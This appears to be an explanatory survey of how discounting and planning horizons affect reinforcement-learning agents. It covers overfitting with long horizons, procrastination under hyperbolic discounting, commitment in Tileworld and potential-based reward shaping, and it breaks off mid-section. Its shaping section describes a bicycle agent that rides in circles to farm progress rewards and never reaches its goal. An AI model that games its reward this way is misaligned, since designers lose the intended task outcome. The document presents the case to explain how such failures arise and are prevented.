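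Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, give a two-step example in which going left earns 0.5 points at each step, and going right earns nothing and then 2 points. With discount factor γ, left is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ and right is worth 2γ, so right is better when γ is above 1/3. In their larger example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a wall, losing 1 point per step, or half a point per step in a puddle on the way. When γ is below about 0.7, the agent prefers to stay in the puddle and scores a total of −11, while the best route scores −6.5.

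If the agent knows the MDP exactly and has unlimited computation, any γ above the Blackwell discount factor is high enough. But no single value below 1 is high enough for every task, because a longer path at the fork always pushes the threshold closer to 1. It is also hard to find the threshold for a particular task without first solving the task. This assumes that γ is the same for every step of delay. Other kinds of discounting can make an agent abandon its own plan.

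### Overfitting with a long horizon

The case for looking less far ahead starts with *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015), which separates two discount factors that most descriptions of an MDP combine. The evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, is part of the task and is used to score the agent. The guidance discount factor, γ, is a planner setting that the designer can choose freely. The paper's agent estimates a model from data, treats the estimate as true, and computes the optimal policy for that model using γ.

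Such an agent can overfit, picking a plan because of accidents in its data. Suppose the fork has 20 paths instead of one, each with a prize of 10 points five steps away. Each path lets the agent through only 5% of the time and otherwise leads to nothing. At γ_eval = 0.99, a walk is worth 0.05 × 9.5, or about 0.48 points, so the agent should take the single point. But it doesn't know the probabilities and has tried each path only twice. There is an 87% chance that at least one of the 40 trials succeeded. If one did, the agent estimates that path's chance of success at 50% or more. If it plans with γ = 0.99, it then takes the path, expecting at least 4.75 points.

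An agent that plans with γ = 0.5 cannot make this mistake, because it values even a guaranteed prize five steps away at only 0.31 points. But if each path let the agent through half the time, it would wrongly take the single point over a walk worth about 4.75 points.

Jiang and colleagues fix the rewards and count the policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. When the discount factor γ is 0 and no state has a tie, the only such policy is to take the action with the largest immediate reward, so data about transitions can't change the choice. As γ rises, the set of candidates can grow, and no policy drops out. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, unless the highest available reward is the same in every state. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at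 least 256 of 1,024.

The set never loses a member as γ rises, because slowing the world down can cancel out the rise. If a policy is optimal in some world at γ = 0.9, we can slow that world down by making the agent stay where it is with probability 10/11 at each step. An agent with γ = 0.99 ranks all policies in the slowed world exactly as an agent with γ = 0.9 ranks them in the original, so the policy is also in the set at γ = 0.99.

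### The bound of Jiang and colleagues

The planning loss is the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent computes, both measured in the true MDP at γ_eval, from whichever starting state makes the gap largest. If the agent knows the rewards and has seen m outcomes of every action in every state, then with probability at least 1−δ:

loss ≤ Rmax (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2Rmax / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SA|Π| / δ) / 2m]

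Rmax is the largest possible reward for one step and |Π| is the number of candidate policies at γ.

The first term covers the loss from planning with too low a discount factor, which occurs even when the model is perfect. It equals Rmax times the difference between the two discount horizons. With γ_eval = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the term is 100 − 10 = 90. It falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval.

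The second term covers the loss from the inaccurate model. It rises with γ, partly because the planner has more candidates to choose from and partly because errors in the model add up over more steps. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the agent collects more data. The best γ balances the two terms, so it increases with the amount of data. If |Π| is set to its maximum, the bound is smallest at a discount horizon proportional to √m, so looking ten times as far ahead takes a hundred times as much data.

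The bound is far too loose to use for choosing γ. For 10 states, 2 actions and 95% confidence, using it gives a discount horizon of 10 steps only once the agent has about 11,000 samples of every action in every state. Even then, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 95, and the largest possible return is 100. Jiang and colleagues also proved a version for agents that have to estimate the rewards, which uses a more refined measure than the number of policies.

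### Experiments with estimated models

Experiments show the same trade-off with much less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, where each action could lead to 5 of the states, and set γ_eval to 0.99. For each MDP, they produced 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random actions). The smallest datasets averaged 2.5 observations per state-action pair, and the largest averaged 25. The agent estimated a model from each dataset and planned with values of γ between 0 and 0.99.

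In a typical MDP, the loss fell and then rose as γ increased. More data lowered the loss and raised the γ at which it was lowest. Averaged over all the MDPs, the best γ stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 runs, although the task used 0.99. The further ahead an agent planned, the better its policy performed in its own estimated model, as happens with overfitting in other kinds of machine learning.

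Limited computation can have the same effect as limited data. In the RockSample benchmark, a simulated robot searches for valuable rocks using a noisy sensor. The planner had an accurate simulator but could run only a fixed number of simulations before each move. Whether it ran 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000, it earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth, out of depths up to 20, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. Planning too far ahead with too few simulations took longer and produced worse plans.

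A designer can choose γ by cross-validation, which tests a plan on data not used to make it. The method splits the data into parts, estimates one model from all but one part and a second model from the part left out, and then scores plans from the first model in the second at γ_eval. With three parts, this came close to the performance of the best fixed γ for each dataset size. No single value did so at every size, because γ = 0.3 did much worse with plenty of data and γ = 0.99 did much worse with little. The method can be biased because a model estimated from a small held-out part can make the world look less random than it is, which makes a short-sighted plan score too high.

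An agent facing a new task doesn't always need a short horizon, because prior knowledge can replace some of the data. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that meets a series of related tasks and combines its observations in each with an average from earlier ones. In a random MDP with 10 states, giving more weight to accurate prior knowledge reduced the loss and raised the best γ, without any more data from the task itself. The paper's formula gives earlier experience more weight if the tasks are alike and less as data from the current task accumulates.

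### When shallow planning costs little

A short horizon may also be harmless with an exact model. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identified features of the rewards, of the transitions and of the two together that limit the loss. Two of them are easy to interpret:

- Value-function variation (κ) is the largest difference in value between any two states under the policy that is optimal at the planner's γ. If it is small, it hardly matters where the agent ends up.
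- Action variation is the most that a change of action can alter the probabilities of the next state. Half of it, written q here, is the share of probability that moves. If q is 0, actions affect only the immediate reward, and an agent with γ = 0 is optimal.

Lefebvre and Durand restate the resulting bound, with γ_B for the Blackwell discount factor:

loss ≤ qκ(γ_B − γ) / [(1 − γ_B)(1 − γ_B(1 − q))]

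Suppose γ_B is 0.99 and the agent plans with γ = 0.9. If no two states differ in value by more than 1, the loss is at most 9, even if actions fully determine the next state. The first term of the 2015 bound is 90 because it does not depend on the task's structure. Limiting how much actions affect the next state lowers the new bound slowly, to about 8.3 with q = 0.1 and about 4.5 with q = 0.01, because small effects can still matter when an agent repeats them over a long time.

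Lefebvre and Durand give an example of a task that needs little foresight: a recommender system whose suggestions don't affect how users respond to later ones. At the fork, by contrast, the choice completely determines the next state (q = 1), and the states that follow differ greatly in value, so neither feature limits the loss.

The random MDPs in these experiments are more like the recommender system than the fork. Each action leads to several states at random, so the effects of one choice soon fade. In Lefebvre and Durand's random MDPs, even planning with γ = 0 lost only a few per cent of the optimal value on average when the model was exact. The low values of γ that did best in the 2015 experiments therefore shouldn't serve as defaults for tasks with a single distant reward.

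### Partial observability

An agent that cannot tell some states apart may also have less use for a long horizon. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states and merged states at random, so that the agent could distinguish only 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 of them. For each version, they lowered γ from 1 in steps of 0.01 until the optimal policy changed. The γ at which it changed tended to be lower when the agent could distinguish fewer states. With all the states merged into one, γ = 0 still gave the optimal policy, because the agent could only pick the action with the best average reward.

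Merging states averages their values, which brings high and low values closer together and hides some of the actions' effects. Lefebvre and Durand proved that merging can't increase action variation. Value-function variation usually fell in the experiments too, but sometimes rose at γ = 0.99.

They also trained agents with PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the highest discount factor they tried, γ = 0.98, worked best. With a little noise in the sensors, some lower values did better. With a lot of noise, the agents couldn't learn the task at any γ. This experiment is harder to interpret than the one with random MDPs, because γ affects how the network trains as well as how far ahead the agent looks.

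The agents with merged states reacted only to their latest observation, and Lefebvre and Durand compared them with the best policy available to such agents. The result doesn't apply to an agent that can remember what it has seen or give up some reward to find out more. For that agent, poor information can be a reason to look further ahead, because a test reduces reward before it brings any benefit.

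*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) measures how discounting affects this kind of investment. For each action, the agent earns a bonus equal to the expected reduction in its uncertainty. In the Diagnosis task, it has to identify which of four conditions is present, using tests that are right 80% of the time. It loses 1 point per test, earns 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 50 for a wrong one. In the Bandit task, it inspects four options at half a point each before choosing one. In Tiger, it has to work out which of two doors hides a tiger by listening alone.

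| Task | Observations at γ = 0.99 | Observations at γ = 0.95 | Success at γ = 0.99 | Success at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 9.88 | 6.08 | 97.2% | 89.2% |
| Bandit | 4.95 | 2.06 | 85.6% | 60.4% |
| Tiger | 4.38 | 4.26 | 99.2% | 99.8% |

At γ = 0.95, the agent still gathered information, but in Diagnosis and Bandit it now took only about as many observations as a planner without the bonus. Its average reward fell from −1.56 to −2.56 in Diagnosis and from 6.23 to 5.41 in Bandit.

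Cooper and Velasquez attribute the drop to heavier discounting leaving too short a horizon for all the observations the agent needs. That doesn't quite fit, because a discount horizon of 20 steps is longer than any of these runs of tests, and the agent looked only two or three steps ahead in Diagnosis and Bandit anyway. A more likely reason is that waiting lowers the value of the reward by more than a test adds. A test in Diagnosis earns a bonus of at most about 0.19 points. Delaying a reward of 10 by one step lowers its value by 0.1 points at γ = 0.99 but by 0.5 at γ = 0.95, which is more than the bonus. A modest change in γ can therefore remove a behaviour if the benefit of each step is small.

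### Planning in learned world models

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, so that an agent can test plans without carrying them out. *HaM-World* (2026) tests how the planning horizon affects an agent with such a model on four simulated control tasks. The planner samples many action sequences, scores them with the model, and samples new ones close to the best. The agent then takes the first action and plans again. The researchers trained the agent with a horizon of 6 steps, then varied the horizon without retraining the network.

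| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon | Return at best horizon | Return at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swing a pole upright) | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Cheetah (run) | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Finger (spin an object) | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

Looking 20 steps ahead took three to five times as long as looking 6 steps ahead and gave worse results on three of the four tasks. The model's errors grow because it starts each prediction from the previous one. On Finger, the prediction error rose from 0.72 after 3 steps to 11.55 after 20.

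Prediction error can't be the whole explanation. Reacher had the largest error at 20 steps, 14.05, but lost only 16% of its return, while Finger lost 86%. The planner also had the same number of samples at every horizon, and good sequences of 20 actions are harder to find by sampling than good sequences of 6. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this harder search from that of prediction error, and it covers only one planner.

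With a 6-step horizon, the planner here is much less short-sighted than the depth-6 planner at the fork, because it adds a learned estimate of the value of everything after the last simulated step. N-step returns use the same idea. The horizon therefore determines how long the agent relies on its world model before it switches to its value estimate, and the best horizon depends on which of the two is more accurate.

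### Training with a discount factor close to 1

Some training methods have also had trouble with long horizons. In 2020, Tessler and Mannor trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored it on its undiscounted total reward over 1,000 steps. They compared standard training with their own method, reward tweaking, with five training runs per setting. The table gives average scores.

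| γ | Standard training | Reward tweaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 |

In Tessler and Mannor's experiments, scores clearly break down at γ = 1. They concluded that training becomes unstable above γ = 0.99, but the difference between 0.99 and 0.995 is well within the variation between runs. They attributed the breakdown to noise in learning. TD3 trains a network partly on its own estimates of later values, and with γ close to 1, errors in those estimates pass back to earlier states almost undiminished.

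Reward tweaking keeps the low discount factor but changes the reward. It learns a new reward whose discounted return ranks past runs in the same order as their original undiscounted totals. Such a reward exists for any γ above 0, because dividing the reward at time t by γᵗ cancels the discount. With γ = 0.9 and a prize 22 steps away at the fork, this raises the prize from 10 to about 102, so the agent walks to it. The method improved the average score at every γ below 1, although some gains were small compared with the variation between runs. It did not prevent the breakdown at γ = 1.

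This finding covers one algorithm on one task and doesn't set a general limit on γ. Laidlaw and colleagues trained PPO and DQN without discounting on the BRIDGE tasks, which last up to 200 steps, and both algorithms solved many of them.

### When is a short horizon a mistake?

A short horizon makes sense when an agent's predictions about later steps are too unreliable to help it choose between plans. It is a mistake when the agent has good evidence about later rewards, or could get it with a reasonable amount of resources, but the horizon is too short for that evidence to affect its choice. The mistake does the most harm when the agent can't undo the choice.

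The horizon should therefore grow as the agent learns. A designer can start with a low γ chosen by cross-validation, using the task's own discount factor to score the results. The designer should repeat this whenever the agent has substantially more data, because a γ that suited 50 observations will probably be too low for 5,000.

Cross-validation can't detect a reward that is missing from the data. If no run has reached the end of the path at the fork, walking looks worthless at every γ, so the test gives no reason to look further ahead. A designer who suspects a prize at the end should send the agent down the path a few times before settling on a short horizon.

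## Why would an agent abandon its own long-term plan?

An agent can choose a good long-term plan and drop it halfway, even though it has learned nothing new that would justify the change. Some agents do this because they rank the same options differently simply as time passes, so they may keep making good plans without ever carrying one out.

### Time consistency

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who has chosen the best way to spread their spending over time will stick to that plan if everything turns out as expected. Usually they won't, because the weight they give a future pleasure depends on how far away it is, and that distance shrinks every day. A weight tied to a calendar date doesn't cause this problem. Someone who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday has as strong a reason in March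 as in August.

Exponential discounting, or discounting by γ, also depends on distance, but it doesn't make an agent change its plan. Each step that passes multiplies the weight of every future reward by 1/γ, so the ranking of those rewards stays the same. An agent on its way to the fork compares 1 point with 10γⁿ whether the fork is one step away or fifty.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse an agent's preferences as rewards get closer. It gives a reward k steps away the weight 1/(1 + hk), where h controls how steeply the weight falls. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. The formula reproduces this with h = 0.2 per day. From 30 days away, the $110 is worth $15.28 to the agent and the $100 only $14.29. On the day itself, the $100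 is worth $100 and the $110 only $91.67. The preference reverses once the $100 is less than five days away. An exponential discounter with daily discount factor γ always values the $110 at 1.1γ times the $100, so its preference never reverses.

Lattimore and Hutter call discounting time consistent if an agent's later choices match its earlier plans in every possible environment. They prove that this requires the weights an agent uses later to be a fixed multiple of the weights it gave the same rewards at the start. If the weights depend only on delay, only exponential discounting meets this condition, as Strotz had found. A reward k steps away now will be k−1 steps away after the next step, so the ratio between the weights for k−1 and k must be the same for every k, which makes the weights exponential in k.

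Reward weights that depend on a date can be consistent without being exponential. For example, an agent that counts every reward in full until step 1,000 and ignores all later rewards has no reason to change its plans.

### Procrastination

Economists often replace the hyperbolic curve with a simpler rule, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies everything after the present by an extra factor β. An agent with β below 1 has a present bias. Suppose β is 0.5, there is no other discounting, and a task costs 1 on the day the agent does it and pays 1.5 the day after. The agent has three options:

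- Do it today: −1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25
- Do it tomorrow: 0.5 × (−1 + 1.5) = +0.25
- Never do it: 0

The agent decides to do the task tomorrow. The next day, the same calculation gives the same answer, so it postpones the task again. It never does the task, although doing it on any day would bring a net gain of 0.5.

A deadline would not help here, because on the last day the agent would value doing the task at −0.25 and skipping it at 0, so it would skip it. The agent needs to bind itself in advance, which Strotz calls precommitment. Today it would give up as much as 0.25 for a guarantee that it will do the task tomorrow. Strotz thought precommitment explained why people join Christmas savings clubs that pay little interest, and he chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so.

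### A lookahead window that moves with the agent

A planner with a fixed lookahead can procrastinate even without discounting. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a prize once, at any step. The prize is worth 1 − 1/(t+2) at step t, so its value rises from 1/2 at step 0 to 2/3 at step 1 and 3/4 at step 2, and then keeps approaching 1.

At step 0, a planner of depth 2 compares a prize of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At step 1 it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. It always plans to collect the prize at the last step it considers, but that step moves one later each time, so it never collects anything. The same happens at any larger fixed depth. A planner of depth 1 does better because it considers only the current prize, so it takes 1/2 immediately.

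*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to an agent incorrectly predicting its own actions. The depth-2 planner makes this mistake at step 0, when it predicts that it will collect the prize at step 1.

More lookahead alone can't solve this problem. Waiting always increases the prize, so even an agent with unlimited foresight has no best time to stop unless it discounts future rewards or has an end date. With γ = 0.9, the discounted prize is 0.5 at step 0, 0.6 at step 1, 0.61 at step 2 and 0.58 at step 3, so the agent stops at step 2 and collects the undiscounted prize of 0.75. A depth-2 planner with the same discount factor also stops there, because 0.75 now is better than 0.8 one step later, which is worth only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the agent instead has a fixed end date of ten steps in total, its planning window shrinks instead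 of moving forward, and it collects 10/11 at the last step.

Receding-horizon planning, which some language-model agents also use, has a moving window of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth seldom show serious inconsistency, presumably because most strategic games don't have rewards like these. They also prove that small inconsistencies lead to only small losses of reward. For a planner that discounts by γ and stops at depth d, with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound implies a loss of at most 2γᵈ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 and a depth of 50, that is about 0.1, while the largest possible return is 10.

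### Kleinberg and Oren's task graphs

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) presents a single model that produces both procrastination and half-finished projects. The model represents a task as a graph of states joined by one-way steps, each with a cost. The agent must get from a start s to a goal t. At each state, it adds the full cost of the next step to β times the cost of all later steps, chooses the route with the lowest total, takes one step and calculates again. The agent is naive, meaning it expects to follow the route it has just chosen.

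In their first example, β is 1/2 and there are three routes:

| Route | True cost | Cost to the agent at s | Cost to the agent at c |
|---|---|---|---|
| s–a–b–t | 16 + 2 + 2 = 20 | 18 | not available |
| s–c–d–t | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 16 | 12 |
| s–c–e–t | 8 + 2 + 16 = 26 | 17 | 10 |

The agent sets out for c, intending to continue to d. At c it goes to e instead because that step costs only 2, but finishing from e costs another 16. The total cost is 26, which is higher than that of both its original plan and the lowest-cost route.

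If there is a reward at the goal and the agent may quit, it can also abandon a task partway through. Suppose the first step takes 1 unit of effort, the second takes 4, and the reward is worth 7. The agent gives half weight to everything after the current step. At the start, it compares an effort of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 with a reward of 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so it begins. After the first step, it compares 4 with 3.5, so it quits.

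Kleinberg and Oren show how large the losses can be with a harsher version of a story by the economist George Akerlof, who put off sending a package day after day. In their version, the cost of finishing grows each day and waiting has no cost of its own. If the cost grows by 50% a day and the agent counts future costs at half their value, finishing tomorrow always seems to cost 25% less than finishing now, because 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. An agent that must finish by day 20 therefore waits until then and incurs a cost of about 3,325 instead of 1.

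The ratio of the agent's cost to the lowest possible cost can grow exponentially with the number of states. But Kleinberg and Oren prove that this can happen only if the graph contains a large version of Akerlof's problem, a long chain of states with a separate route from each to the goal. A task that offers few chances to postpone it therefore cannot produce losses on that scale.

Removing options can therefore help, which is never true for a time-consistent agent. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student on a three-week course with two projects to complete. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Finishing the course is worth 16 in the same units, and her β is 1/2.

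She does nothing in the first week, planning to do one project in each of the other two weeks. In the second week, doing one project now and one later costs 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 by her reckoning, while leaving both to the last week costs 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so she waits. In the last week, doing both projects costs 9 and the reward is worth only 8 to her, so she drops out. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she does one then and one in the third week. Her true gain is then 16 − 9 = 7, instead of a loss of 2.

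Removing too many options can backfire, because an agent sometimes reaches the goal only by wrongly predicting what it will do later. Kleinberg and Oren compare this to someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert violinist, finds the work too demanding and settles for playing as a hobby. That person would never have started if a concert career had not been an option.

Dividing a task can also get more people to finish it. Suppose β is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a population, and a task takes 3 units of effort for a reward worth 4. If the task comes in one piece, only the 25% of people with β of at least 3/4 do it. If the designer splits it into a step that takes 1 unit of effort followed by a step that takes 2, everyone with β of at least 1/2 does both, so the share who finish doubles to 50% and nobody gives up halfway.

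### Agents that foresee their own choices

A sophisticated agent has the same present bias as a naive one but predicts it correctly. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) compares the two. Suppose writing a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and the present-bias factor β is 1/2.

On Thursday, the naive agent compares an effort of 1 now with a discounted effort of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 on Friday, so it waits. On Friday, it compares 1.5 with 0.5 × 2.25 = 1.125 and waits again, so it writes the report on Saturday with an effort of 2.25. The sophisticated agent knows on Thursday that it would also wait on Friday. It therefore compares 1 now with 1.125 for Saturday and writes the report immediately.

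When an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest cost, this foresight removes the exponential losses. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than 1/β times the lowest possible cost, or twice the lowest cost when β = 1/2. An agent that overestimates its bias still has a limit on its losses, but one that underestimates it can do as badly as a naive agent.

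Foresight can hurt an agent that is deciding when to collect a reward rather than when to do something unpleasant. Suppose a prize is worth 1 on day 0 and grows by 50% a day until day 10, when it reaches 57.7. An agent with β = 1/2 halves the value of any reward it has to wait for. A naive agent plans to wait until day 10 but gives in on day 9 and takes 38.4. A sophisticated agent knows it would give in on day 9, so on day 8 it would compare 25.6 now with 0.5 × 38.4 = 19.2 and take the prize. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so it takes the prize on day 0, when it is worth 1.

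Kleinberg and colleagues show that this reversal is general. A naive agent always collects at least a fraction β of the best possible total, while a sophisticated one may collect an exponentially small share. They also show that removing a small fraction of the steps in a graph can prevent the worst of these losses. In the prize example, removing the option of collecting on day 9 is enough. On day 8, the agent then compares collecting 25.6 immediately with waiting for 57.7, which it values at 0.5 × 57.7 = 28.8. It waits, as it does on every earlier day, and collects the full 57.7.

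Foresight alone doesn't help the agent whose task takes 1 unit of effort and brings a reward of 1.5. The agent correctly predicts that it will never do the task, so it stops planning to do it.

Foresight helps the planner with the moving window. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game against its later selves, and look for a policy that no player would want to depart from. With a depth of 2, there are two such policies, collecting at even steps and at odd steps. The player at step 0 does best to wait and let the next one collect 2/3. Larger problems may have many such policies with different values, and it isn't clear how the players would settle on one. Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

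### Commitment as a way to save reasoning

Even an agent with perfectly consistent preferences has a reason to stick to its plans, because reasoning takes time and the world may change in the meantime. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue that a major purpose of a plan is to limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do. An agent that has decided to attend a meeting only has to work out how to get there, and can ignore options that would make it miss the meeting. A plan can also be incomplete, as when someone decides to buy a book but leaves open how to pay for it.

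In one design for agents with limited resources, a filter checks each new option against the agent's plans. The agent considers an option that is compatible with them and drops one that isn't without further thought, unless it meets a condition for an override, such as a large potential saving. The filter must take much less computation than the reasoning it replaces. An agent is cautious when it stops to reconsider its plan in light of a conflicting option, and bold when it ignores the option and carries on.

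Bratman and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with Rosie, a repair robot that sets off to replace the tube in a faulty computer display. If Rosie finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down, reconsidering the plan saves an expensive part. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, and repair is only slightly better than replacement, Rosie may spend more time comparing the two than the better choice is worth. Rosie may also do best to ignore a slightly different spare tube on site, even if it is a little better than the one it brought.

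No override rule can avoid every mistake. A more sensitive rule misses fewer opportunities but wastes more time on reconsideration. Bratman and colleagues add that an agent isn't at fault for ignoring a better option if finding out that it was better would have taken more effort than the gain was worth.

This kind of commitment is looser than Strotz's precommitment, which tries to make changing the plan impossible or expensive. Strotz thought people don't precommit more often because of uncertainty, which makes them also willing to pay to keep their options open.

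### How often should an agent reconsider?

The value of commitment should depend on how fast the world changes. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette (1990) presented in *Introducing the Tileworld*. An agent in Tileworld earns points by moving tiles into holes while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear. Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that commitment can be effective in a changing world.

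In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to manage its fuel and earned more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. The experiment tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The least committed agent stopped to assess every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

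More committed agents tended to score higher, although beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. As the world sped up, the most committed agent's advantage over the least committed one grew and then shrank. In a slow world, there are few new options to filter out and plenty of time to think about them. As the world speeds up, new options arrive more often and the agent has less time to think about them. In a very fast world, the agent can finish only a small share of the available tasks, so missing a good one matters more.

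These results only partly support the objection that commitment is harmful when the world changes fast. Commitment helped less at high speeds, but its value never became negative in the range Pollack tested. At the highest speed, both agents failed at nearly everything, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The results don't justify blind commitment either, because even the most committed agent sometimes reconsidered. A robot that ignores an approaching car would also lose much more than a Tileworld agent that ignores a new hole, which loses only the points for that hole.

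An agent can also decide as it goes whether reconsidering is worthwhile. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge designed an agent that treats thinking as one of the actions it can choose. Before each step, it compares the value of the next action in its plan with the estimated value of what it would do after reconsidering, minus a penalty for the time reconsidering takes. In Tileworld, this agent outperformed agents with a fixed policy for when to reconsider. But it needs to know in advance how the world tends to change, and the method assumes that this pattern stays the same.

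## How do rewards for intermediate steps lead agents away from the goal?

If a designer adds rewards for progress, an agent can keep collecting them forever and never finish the task. Unlike the procrastinating agents, this one carries out its plan consistently. The plan earns more reward than reaching the goal, so a more patient agent may be more likely to choose it.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

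In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning rewards while heading towards the goal and losing nothing while heading away.

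A straight path is enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose the goal is five steps away, reaching it pays 10 points and ends the run, and γ is 0.99. The designer adds 1 point for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. Walking straight to the goal then returns

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + 10γ⁴ ≈ 14.5

An agent that steps forwards and back forever earns 1 point on every second step, which returns

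1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.3

The loop is worth more than three times as much as the walk. Even an agent right next to the goal does better by turning back, because the last step gives 11 points and returning to the loop is worth about 49.7.

Heavier discounting would solve this problem. At γ = 0.9, the loop is worth 5.3 and the walk 10.7, so the agent goes to the goal. The loop is better once γ passes about 0.96. At γ = 0.99, the designer could compensate by raising the final reward to about 50, but at γ = 0.999 it would have to be about 500.

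Another remedy is to subtract 1 point for each step away. The loop is then worth 1 − γ + γ² − …, or about 0.5. This small value is still positive because each penalty comes one step after the bonus it offsets, so discounting shrinks the penalty slightly more.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to make the offset exact in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traces their result to the bicycle's failure. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a score, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

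F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem says that every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

To prove this, take any run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted bonuses for the first T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, with the same discount both times. The result is a telescoping sum, in which everything cancels except the first and last terms. The last term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. The shaped return is then the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent's actions cannot change its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. This preserves the policies' ranking and the gaps between them, so a policy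 that was within 0.1 of the best still is.

For the straight path, suppose Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal, which is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward earns a bonus of 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and stepping back again earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. One loop adds 1.04 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.1, and repeating it forever adds 5 points in total. Walking straight to the goal and standing still also add 5 each. With the prize included, walking to the goal returns about 14.6, while looping returns only 5.

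Potential-based shaping is also necessary, in a limited sense. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the MDP, because for each such bonus there is a task in which it changes the best policy for the worse. The bonus may still be harmless in other tasks. For example, the simple progress bonus isn't potential-based, yet at γ = 0.9 the agent still walks to the goal. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a bonus is safe if its expected value is the same for every action in every state. But checking this requires the transition probabilities, which designers who use reinforcement learning usually don't have.

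### When the bonuses stop cancelling

If the run ends after N steps, the last term of the sum, γᴺΦ(s_N), remains. It depends on where the run ended and therefore on what the agent did. Grześ gives an example in which the agent starts from a state with potential 0 and can reach two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With the bonus, the totals are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the one with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

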